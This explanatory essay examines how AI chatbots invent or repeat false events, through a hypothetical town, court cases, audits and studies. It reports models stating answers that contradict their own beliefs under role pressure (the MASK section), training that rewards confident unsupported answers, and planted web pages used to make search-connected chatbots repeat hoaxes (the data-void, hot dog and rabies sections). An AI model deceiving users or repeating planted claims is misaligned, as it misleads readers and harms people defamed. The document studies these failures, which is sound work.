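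The duty to label covers only some uses of the Dunmarrow report. The novelist is not publishing to inform the public, and a worksheet for one class is hardly a publication. The public would most like the duty to cover the hoaxer, but the Act does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. A private individual who posts the fake from a personal account may therefore have no duty to label it, and would be unlikely to obey one. A company that runs a network of fake news sites does have the duty, but a European regulator would have to find the company to enforce it.

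The required disclosure also covers only how a text was produced. An accurate summary of a council meeting and an invented murder would carry the same notice if nobody had reviewed them, so readers couldn't tell from it which event had happened. Other laws deal with the falsehood itself. In Germany, the media lawyer Christian Solmecke classes convincing forgeries of media posts as forged electronic documents, which can be a criminal offence, and defamation or incitement may be added depending on the content. News organisations whose brand a forger has used can also seek injunctions and damages, according to Niklas Mühleis, an IT and AI lawyer. A town with no brand and no named victim has a weaker position, and the residents of Dunmarrow might find that no one has the right to sue.

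## How does a hallucination differ from disinformation?

A hoaxer's fake report on Dunmarrow's housing crisis and a model's unprompted one could match word for word. The difference lies in how the text came about and what someone did with it. Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Does a person know that the claim is false and want others to believe it?
2. Does the model hold information that contradicts the claim?
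3. Does the model or a person offer the text as true?

A text is disinformation only if the answer to the first question is yes. The question about the model's information matters because a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one looks less like a mistaken witness and more like a dishonest one. Here, a model "holds information" if it would answer correctly when asked neutrally, whether or not it is aware of anything.

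| Case | Does a person know, and want belief? | Does the model hold contrary information? | Offered as true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is new in Dunmarrow?", answered with a crisis | No | Probably not | Yes, by the model | Hallucination |
| "What caused Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis?", answered with causes | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes, by the model | Hallucination |
| "Write a news report on the Dunmarrow housing crisis" | Depends on the user | Sometimes | Depends on what the user does with it | Fabricated report; disinformation if a user who knows better publishes it as news |
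| A novel about the crisis | No | Makes no difference | No | Fiction |
| A content farm publishes the report unchecked | No, but the owner doesn't care | Unknown | Yes, by the website | Misinformation |

The content farm, a website that publishes cheap articles in bulk to earn advertising money, is hard to classify. Its owner has chosen not to check whether the crisis is real, but doesn't know that it is invented, so the report is not disinformation. The case of the man in Gansu who spread a false report of a train crash is clearer. He wanted clicks and had no political aim, but according to the police he made the story up, so it was disinformation.

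A text can also change category when another source repeats it. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's joke about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact.

### Error, bullshit or lie?

*New sources of inaccuracy* opens with the bee story. Its author, the communication researcher Shao, arranges false statements around a ring according to how much control people have over them. Deliberate deception and badly worded prompts are at the bottom, where human control is greatest. Errors introduced by well-meant safeguards come next. Hallucinations are at the top, because a user starts the exchange but does not choose the falsehood. Shao compares the causes to slices of Swiss cheese. The training data, the training process and the checks on the output each have holes, and a false statement gets through when the holes line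 up.

The ring is useful for comparing how much control users have in the Dunmarrow prompts. A user who asks what is new contributes almost nothing to the invented crisis, while a user who asks about its causes supplies the crisis and leaves only the details to the model. But the ring doesn't separate users by intent. A hoaxer and a person who phrased a question carelessly both belong at the bottom, though only the hoaxer knows that the claim is false.

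Shao is also inconsistent about whether hallucination is misinformation, calling it a "distinct form of misinformation" in the introductory summary but "technically and conceptually different from misinformation" in the conclusion. The summary is correct by the essay's own definition, which counts any content that contradicts the best available evidence as misinformation, whatever the cause. In the conclusion, Shao probably means that hallucination differs from *human* misinformation, as one of the essay's headings states.

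Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, reject the word "hallucination" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). The word suggests that a program normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, whereas the same process produces both true and false sentences. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues separate "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether one can ascribe intentions to it.

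They are right about the process, but calling models indifferent to truth goes too far. Models abstain more often when their internal confidence is low, and features that respond to unfamiliar names help trigger refusals. A program wholly indifferent to truth would not do this. Frankfurt's term fits the content farm's owner much better, because the owner could check the story and doesn't bother.

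DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, also uses Frankfurt's idea, but blames a particular stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. DeVilling argues that raters favour complete, polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound reliable whether or not it has grounds. The essay defines bullshit as a communicative act whose force depends on the impression it makes instead of on evidence. This definition does not require intention, and DeVilling expressly denies that the model is an intentional deceiver. "Liar" is therefore an odd word for the title, since a liar in Frankfurt's scheme does track the truth.

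Some of the essay's examples are weaker than they look. In one, a user asks for code that uses "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'", and the model writes it and praises the library's speed. The user had called the library hypothetical, so the code may just continue the user's fiction, although the claim about speed reads like a statement of fact. In another, a model gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and doesn't admit that it has no access to the time until the user points this out. The admission doesn't show that the model had this information beforehand, because the user had just provided it.

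The essay's point about wording is stronger. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70 percent and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, readers can't tell that 15 are likely to be wrong. DeVilling would have the model match its wording to its confidence, stating answers plainly above 90 percent and openly admitting doubt below 60. This would help a reader who asks about Dunmarrow if the model's confidence is low when it invents a crisis.

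The argument is at best a partial explanation of where invented events come from. Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining alone produces false statements, before any human has rated a reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku made up an answer about which sport someone with an obscure name played when prompted outside a chat, but declined to in a chat, so the later training reduced invention in that case. Human ratings probably affect the confident tone more than the false content.

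### Models that contradict their own answers

These accounts hold that a model's falsehoods are not lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, challenges the idea that a model can only be mistaken. Most tests of truthfulness compare a model's answer with the facts, so they can't distinguish a mistaken model from a dishonest one. MASK compares the answer with the model's own answers elsewhere.

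In the test, researchers first ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms. If its answers are consistent, they treat that answer as the model's belief. They then give the model a reason to say something else, such as a job promoting a product or an organisation, and ask again. A reply that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief to contradict, so its reply does not count as a lie.

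A Dunmarrow version could begin with three neutral questions to establish that the model does not believe the town has a housing crisis. A new prompt would then give the model the role of press officer for a builder who would profit from a crisis, and a journalist would ask whether the town has one. If the model answers yes, it has contradicted its own belief, and a better memory for facts would not have prevented that.

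Ren and colleagues found that leading models often made such false statements under pressure. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Measures against hallucination therefore can't prevent every false statement, because a model can hold an accurate belief and still contradict it.

The word "lie" is debatable here. The prompt supplies the motive, and a model that plays a press officer may be continuing a role. Anthropic would class that as a performative assertion if both sides knew about the role, but the journalist in the example doesn't and would take the reply as information. "Belief" here means only a stable pattern of answers. MASK gives good evidence that models sometimes make statements that contradict their other answers, but it doesn't show that they want to deceive anyone.

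Most hallucinations would not count as lies under this test. The chatbot that gave three different titles for one dissertation had no stable answer to contradict. But the behavior of GPT-OSS 20B falls between hallucination and lying. It rarely treated Jung and Gonen's invented events as real when asked whether they existed, but it usually did when asked where they had happened, even though nobody had pressured it or given it a role. Calling such cases "hallucinations" is misleading if the word suggests that the model lacked the information.

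### The Philadelphia sheriff's news stories

The three questions rarely have clear answers in real cases. In February 2024 the campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff, Rochelle Bilal, removed more than 30 positive news stories from its website after the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that local outlets could not find them in their archives. The Associated Press covered the campaign's explanation in *Philadelphia sheriff caught posting over 30 fake news stories generated by ChatGPT* (Dale and Swenson, 2024). The website had listed the stories, with publication dates, as a "Record of Accomplishments" and attributed four to the Inquirer and the rest to three local broadcasters.

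The campaign said it gave talking points to an outside consultant, who entered them into ChatGPT, and that the chatbot "generated fake news articles to support the initiatives" in the prompt. The campaign also said the stories described real events. If so, the sheriff's achievements were real and ChatGPT invented only the press coverage of them, which is still an event that never happened. The coverage mattered more to voters because it suggested that independent journalists had confirmed the campaign's claims.

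The website presented the stories as true. ChatGPT probably had no information that contradicted them, because a model has no complete index of a local broadcaster's output. It is unclear whether anyone knew they were false. If the consultant asked for a list of existing coverage, ChatGPT hallucinated it and the consultant failed to check. If the consultant asked for articles in the style of the Inquirer and then listed them as the Inquirer's, that was disinformation. The campaign did not publish the prompt, and its statement is consistent with either explanation.

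The case is strong evidence that the campaign was careless but only weak evidence that it planned to deceive, which puts it closer to the content farm than to the hoaxer. The campaign could have checked the Inquirer's archive before it published the headlines. The list ended with a disclaimer that made no promise of accuracy, which the Inquirer described as new. Someone may have added it because they doubted the stories, or only after reporters started asking. Mike Nellis, who founded an AI tool for political campaigns, called the consultant's conduct "straight up lying", which is more than the evidence supports.

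### Who is liable?

Courts have begun to decide what a company owes people when its model invents events about them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in the US state of Georgia, as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, and did not publish it.

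On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog quotes much of the ruling.

The judge first considered the meaning of the text. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating "actual facts", because Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. In terms of the three questions, the warnings meant that ChatGPT had not really offered the text as true, at least not to him.

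Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He produced no evidence of what a careful publisher in its position would have done differently. The judge refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes errs as negligence in itself, because then no amount of care could protect a developer. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the higher standard of actual malice, which requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

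Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

A claimant with a better case might overcome all three obstacles, so the ruling is a poor guide to future ones. Commentators disagree about its effects. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that it encourages developers to reduce errors, because OpenAI's efforts to do so counted in its favour. Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI, as the market leader, largely sets the standard by which a court would judge it, and that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if warnings are always enough. The objection about warnings is serious, because a warning doesn't help someone who hears the story second-hand.

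A Delaware case shows how much changes once a company has received complaints. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. According to one, he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. In others, a fictitious former wife accused him of abuse or stalking. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up sources for these events. Google does not claim the statements are true.

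Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24. At this stage, a Delaware court has to accept the claimant's allegations and asks only whether the claim could succeed, so the judge did not find Google liable. She also did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

Under the opinion, the intent that matters is that of people, not the model. Starbuck must eventually prove that the individuals at Google responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about it. He alleges that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them, Google's position would differ greatly from OpenAI's in the Walters case. Adams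 had not seen the letters, so this is only a possibility.

Starbuck's other evidence came from the chatbot itself, which allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck can't call the chatbot a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its statements about itself. The judge let both allegations stand until the parties have exchanged evidence, but called the theory of engineered bias "sensational". Google's argument is stronger, because a model could produce a precise number and a dramatic admission in reply to a leading question. Google's own records would be far better evidence of how many users received the false information and whether the bias was deliberate.

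The case is likely to get further than Starbuck's earlier one against Meta, which he dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

German law offers a remedy that doesn't depend on what anyone knew. On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name, and the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes". It then described subscription traps, frequent name changes, and unexpected bills for services such as company listings after telephone calls that never took place. The first source it linked was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

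Google argued that it was only a search engine passing on other people's content. The court disagreed, because the overview reworded and organised the material and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since no website had published the claims. This reasoning applies particularly well to invented events, which often have no human author.

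German law requires no proof of fault for an order to stop, and the court considered what a reasonable, unbiased reader would take the text to mean, not what the speaker intended. The fact that readers could have checked the links did not help Google, because the overview was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges also observed that the overview would be of little use if everyone had to verify it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

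The ruling is only an interim injunction, the court rejected part of the request, and the publishers received no damages. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company says its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web. That defence doesn't fit claims that appeared on no web page. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

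English courts have yet to settle these points. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects a claimant like Walters to struggle in England too, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and a false statement does little harm if its only reader disbelieves it. It is also unclear who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's reply, and hard to establish how many people saw a statement that varies between users. Tedone adds that the Georgia court's view of the reasonable reader may not last, since people are likely to check less as they trust chatbots more.

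A model had named each of these claimants, but a report of an invented housing crisis might not name any real person or company. If the Dunmarrow report named a real landlord as the owner of the closed flats, the landlord could have a claim, and an order like the one in Munich would probably be the easiest to get. The order would protect the landlord's reputation, but would not require anyone to tell the residents that there was no crisis.

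### Moderators, developers and readers

Intent also affects what a platform should do about a false post. Many accounts posting versions of one story, as in the Gansu case, suggest a campaign, and closing the accounts is sensible. A resident who repeats a chatbot's story about Dunmarrow has made a mistake, and a correction under the post would do more good than a ban. Moderators usually can't see the prompt, so they have to infer intent from behaviour, such as whether people repeat the claim, coordinate with others or withdraw it when corrected.

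Developers need different measures for the two problems. Training a model to abstain doesn't stop a hoaxer, who wants the false text, and refusing requests for fake news doesn't prevent hallucinations, which occur without such a request. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that established remedies such as fact-checking rest on the assumption that the source is human, and that people may be less likely to challenge a hallucination because it has no identifiable author or agenda. That is plausible but untested, and the essay calls for research on how persuasive hallucinations are.

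The distinction matters much less to someone who has already believed the story. A family that sells its house cheaply because of an invented crisis loses the same amount whether the inventor was a hoaxer or a chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares, although nobody had meant to mislead anyone. The American forces that prepared to board a Chinese ship were also acting on an error, and the crew would have been in no greater danger if an enemy had planted the report.

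## What happens when the model works from web pages or documents?

Most popular chatbots can now search the web. When a resident asks one about Dunmarrow's housing crisis, the model can write search queries and answer from the pages they return. These pages give it evidence from after its training cutoff, but if someone has published a false page about the crisis, the model can use that page as evidence.

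Since gaining web search, chatbots have given more right answers and more wrong ones. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 percent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they failed to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which exposes models to unreliable pages. But developers had also changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), so search was not the only cause.

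The headline leaves out the change in debunks. NewsGuard counts each answer as a repetition of the claim, a non-response or a debunk, so the share of debunks must have risen from 51 percent in 2024 to 65 percent in 2025. If a debunk earns one point and a repetition loses one, the chatbots' score barely changed, from 33 points per hundred answers to 30. If a repetition loses three points, the score fell from −3 to −40. Whether the newer chatbots were better or worse depends on how much harm a false answer does.

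### Data voids

A data void is a subject with few or no reliable pages, so a single false page can dominate the search results. Data voids were a problem for search engines long before chatbots. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and anyone who searched for the town's name could find them. Dunmarrow is vulnerable to the same problem because few people write about it in an ordinary week.

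How much a single page proves depends on how likely such a page would be if the event had never happened. Let t be the chance that a search finds a report of a crisis if it happened, and f the chance if it didn't. Finding a report multiplies the odds of a crisis by t/f. If t is 0.5, the odds rise 500-fold when false reports are rare (f = 0.001) but only double when a hoaxer may well have published one (f = 0.25), even though the model could receive exactly the same text in both cases.

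In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how chatbots handle data voids. They made up 56 harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and published a web page for each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers. They then took the pages offline. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and credited the explanation to a professor and a safety study that were both invented. Six of the nine answers about the aircraft repeated material from the page and linked to it, and two more only linked to it.

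Across all 56 claims, the false page appeared in 156 answers, or 31 percent. Of these, 144 used its content and linked to it, five used its content without a link, and seven only listed the link. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how much the tone of the question mattered.

| Tone of the question | Answers in which the false page appeared | Answers that used its content without a warning |
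|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31.0%) | 42 of 168 (25.0%) |
| Excited | 57 of 168 (33.9%) | 41 of 168 (24.4%) |
| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28.0%) | 26 of 168 (15.5%) |

The 31 percent includes answers that quoted the page in order to doubt it, so it is not the rate at which the chatbots accepted a false claim. The right-hand column, which comes to 21.6 percent over all three tones, is a better measure of harm. These users had also already heard the claim and asked about it in its own terms, so the study doesn't show how often the false pages would turn up in answers to broader questions. On the other hand, a real campaign could publish many pages for each claim instead of one.

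The study tested two choices open to users, which chatbot to use and whether to sound sceptical, but no defences that a search or AI company could adopt. Neither choice clearly changed how often the false page appeared. The researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not smaller effects. A sceptical tone did make warnings more common. Among answers that used a false page's content, about 41 percent included a warning when the user sounded sceptical, compared with 16 percent when the user's tone was neutral.

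How easily search engines could find the page mattered most. The rate ranged from zero for the least visible pages to 56 percent for the most visible. Features of the text that are supposed to attract chatbots had no detectable effect. False details about recent events appeared in answers most often and conspiracy theories least often, possibly because suspicious questions make models more cautious. A claim tied to the heavily reported Epstein case appeared in only one answer out of nine. That fits the idea that plentiful real coverage crowds out a false page, although a single claim is weak evidence.

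A housing crisis in Dunmarrow would most resemble Guerra and colleagues' claims about recent events. For ethical reasons, they attached odd details to real trade fairs and conferences instead of inventing incidents, so the rate for a wholly invented local crisis is unknown.

They suggest that chatbots should flag claims with little support, but acknowledge that the main difficulty is that true information about obscure subjects also has little support. If Dunmarrow's weekly newspaper were the only source to report a real crisis, a rule against relying on a single page would suppress that report.

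Explanations of how falsehoods reach chatbots differ somewhat. NewsGuard stresses networks that deliberately fill the web with propaganda. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that examined chatbots' links to pro-Kremlin websites and attributed them to gaps in reliable coverage, not to the volume of propaganda. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others supports the view that gaps matter. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, so other coverage of those claims may account for part of the difference. The two explanations are compatible, since propaganda has less competition where reliable pages are scarce.

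### A hot dog contest and a death from rabies

The false claims in two well-known cases from 2026 can be traced to specific web pages. In February the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a post on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It ranked him first, based on a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them while recording the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of them, with their names and cities.

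Germain, not the model, invented the contest, and the chatbots repeated it because nothing else had been written on the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate.

A reporter at Business Insider published a rival page about a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. He suspects his own BBC article contributed to this answer, because it repeated the false ranking while explaining that it was false. If he is right, correcting a false claim can make a model more likely to repeat it when the model picks up the claim but misses the correction. Google and OpenAI told him they knew of the problem and were working on it.

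In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, Search Assist, stated that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The story grew out of a joke on r/poisonai, a group of about 45,000 Reddit users who post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. Their favourite was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A website called WKNA49 then published an article in the style of local news, claiming that Trump had also died after Vance bit him. Search Assist cited this article and an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which did not mention Trump, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*.

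Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the Reddit group and the AI, which made false connections between its sources. That seems fair, because the claim that Trump had died came from WKNA49, but the software added the link to ABC News, which a reader could have taken as confirmation from a national broadcaster. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, though other reports treat the site with more suspicion. If a technology journalist could mistake the site for a real broadcaster, it is less surprising that a model did.

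A data void depends on the words of the search, so one can exist even for a subject as widely covered as the health of the president of the United States. The query in the screenshot that Futurism published was "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death, and almost no reliable page would contain those words together. Search Assist also links each answer to only one or two sources, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages, so a single false article can make up half or all of the evidence.

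The company replied that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It corrected the answer and promised updates. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, also calls the episode deliberate sabotage, meant to draw attention to AI's weaknesses. The episode does not quite fit the usual definition of disinformation, because the Reddit users cared more about getting a program to repeat the story than about getting people to believe it.

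### Why audits give such different results

Several organisations have tested how well chatbots handle the news, and their results range from reassuring to alarming. The tests by NewsGuard and by the American broadcaster NPR, which Huo describes, used false claims already circulating. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked about claims it was investigating. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, asked ordinary news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The company Forum AI did much the same, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

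| Audit | Material | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, 10 chatbots | Answers that repeated the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, 11 chatbots | Answers that repeated the claim | More than 28% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | About 3,000 answers to news questions | Answers with any significant problem | 45% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | More than 3,100 questions, 4 chatbots | Election answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
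| Full Fact, from February 2026 | Claims under investigation, 5 models | Major errors in five months | 39 errors |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions, 6 chatbots | Answers that did not challenge the claim at all | 12 of 180 (7%) |

Much of the variation in error rates comes from differences in what the studies count. The EBU and BBC counted missing or misleading sources and lack of context as well as factual errors. About 31 percent of the answers had serious problems with sourcing, while about 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. Forum AI's figures depend even more on the definition. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers it evaluated contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed when bias and the choice of sources were also counted.

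NPR's good result is also closer to NewsGuard's bad ones than it looks. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion, and as a complete failure if it did none of these. Only 12 of the 180 answers failed completely, but about a quarter were not full debunks, which is close to the 28 percent NewsGuard found in January. NPR also used only a neutral and a leading version of each question, without the malicious requests that NewsGuard's audits include.

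An answer that is only partly wrong can still mislead readers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. The answer said that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR did not count the answer as a debunk, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have been misled.

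NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. On 18 of 120 first pages of search results (15 percent), every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This was more than twice the chatbots' rate of complete failure, even though a search page passed if it contained a single good link, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's mostly debunked the claims, Microsoft Bing's mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The rarity of the questions matters when estimating how often an average user sees a falsehood, but people who have just heard a rumour are the ones likely to ask them.

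Small samples add to the differences. NewsGuard uses only ten claims at a time, and the share of answers that repeated a falsehood went from 28 percent in June 2025 to 20 in July and 35 in August. The models cannot have changed that much in two months, so the choice of claims probably explains most of the change. NewsGuard also reports a fail rate, which counts non-responses as failures. Of the 330 answers in June, NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 as false, 38 as non-responses and 198 as debunks, for a fail rate of 40 percent. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fail rate of 25 percent, of which non-responses made up 5 points.

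Rankings of individual chatbots are even less certain. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10 percent of its answers and Gemini in 17 percent, the two lowest rates in figures that The Decoder published. Each chatbot was tested on three versions of ten claims, so Claude repeated false claims in three of 30 answers and Gemini in five. Even if all 30 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude would run from about 2 to 27 percent. The gap between these two chatbots and the worst one, at 57 percent, is much harder to attribute to chance.

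Counting non-responses as failures can also change what a comparison measures. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects sensitive in Beijing. Such refusals are a serious fault in a news source, but refusing to discuss a false story is different from repeating it.

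Results also vary by language. The French newspaper Les Echos found that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France and its president 58 percent of the time in English and 31 percent in French, according to Euronews. One possible reason is that there is more reliable reporting on French politics in French, which would make the subject closer to a data void in English.

### Full Fact's errors and the companies' objections

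Full Fact's test is the hardest to compare with the others because its results can't be turned into an error rate. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. Of the 39 errors, 33 came before publication and six after. Some of these errors involved several models, and Full Fact does not state how many questions it asked in total.

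Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, and only about seven involved purely written claims or documents. In one of these, Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and criticised Khan's policies. It linked to fake news articles as evidence.

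OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the claims on its consumer website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them.

The objections about access are sound, and the one about links matters a great deal for images, because a model that can't open a picture has to guess from the surrounding text. Google's point about age applies to two of the three Gemini models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also made several of the errors. The retest proves less than Google suggests. Google ran it after hearing from Full Fact, when the fact checks were probably already online, whereas the original questions were asked before publication. The retest shows that Gemini can find a correction once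 one exists. Full Fact had also observed this: all the models that had wrongly treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real gave corrected answers after the fact check appeared.

Outside tests of this kind are also hard to repeat. Bing no longer generates summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft, Google has updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo has removed the rabies story. These corrections help people who ask the same questions later, but they don't show whether the products would handle a new false story any better.

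### Repeating a falsehood and adding one

The NewsGuard and NPR audits measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods that people had already published, so they provide almost no information about how often chatbots invent events. Comparing an answer with the pages the chatbot used can show whether it repeated a false claim from one of them or added the claim itself.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked factual claims in Google's AI Overviews against the cited pages. Huo reports that about one in nine claims had no support in those pages. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and on additional searches. By this measure, fabrication is uncommon when a model works from search results. But an overview usually contains several claims, so the share of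 overviews with at least one unsupported claim must be higher than one in nine.

Companies can avoid false web pages by giving the model a fixed set of trusted documents, as many newsrooms do. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos tested this approach in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), using 300 documents about the legal and political disputes over TikTok in the United States. They gave reporting tasks to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They varied how specific the prompt was and how many documents the tool received, then checked the output sentence by sentence.

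About 30 percent of the outputs contained at least one hallucination. The rate was about 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini but 13 percent for NotebookLM. NotebookLM runs on Google's Gemini models, so the difference from Gemini probably comes at least partly from the software around the model.

The tools rarely made up names or figures. More often they described a source in ways that the documents did not support, or turned one person's opinion into a general statement. These errors can still produce an invented event. Suppose the minutes of Dunmarrow's council record that one councillor called the waiting list for council homes "a crisis in the making". A summary that begins "Dunmarrow's housing crisis worsened this spring" contains no false name, date or number, but it turns the councillor's remark into a crisis already under way. A reader who followed the link would find a genuine document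 about housing.

These results seem to conflict with Eliav's test, in which five models never made up a fact missing from a fictional reference work, but the tasks were different. Eliav asked for single facts that the text either contained or did not. A reporter wants a summary that connects documents and explains why they matter, which gives the model many more chances to add claims the documents don't support. Asking narrow questions about trusted documents is therefore probably safer than asking for a finished article.

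### Real events that models call false

Models also deny things that really happened. In Full Fact's test, Grok wrongly claimed that the political party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a real market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. The fire happened in 2020 and the post that used the footage had a false caption, so Gemini was right to reject the post but gave the wrong reason. Gemini repeated the error after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.

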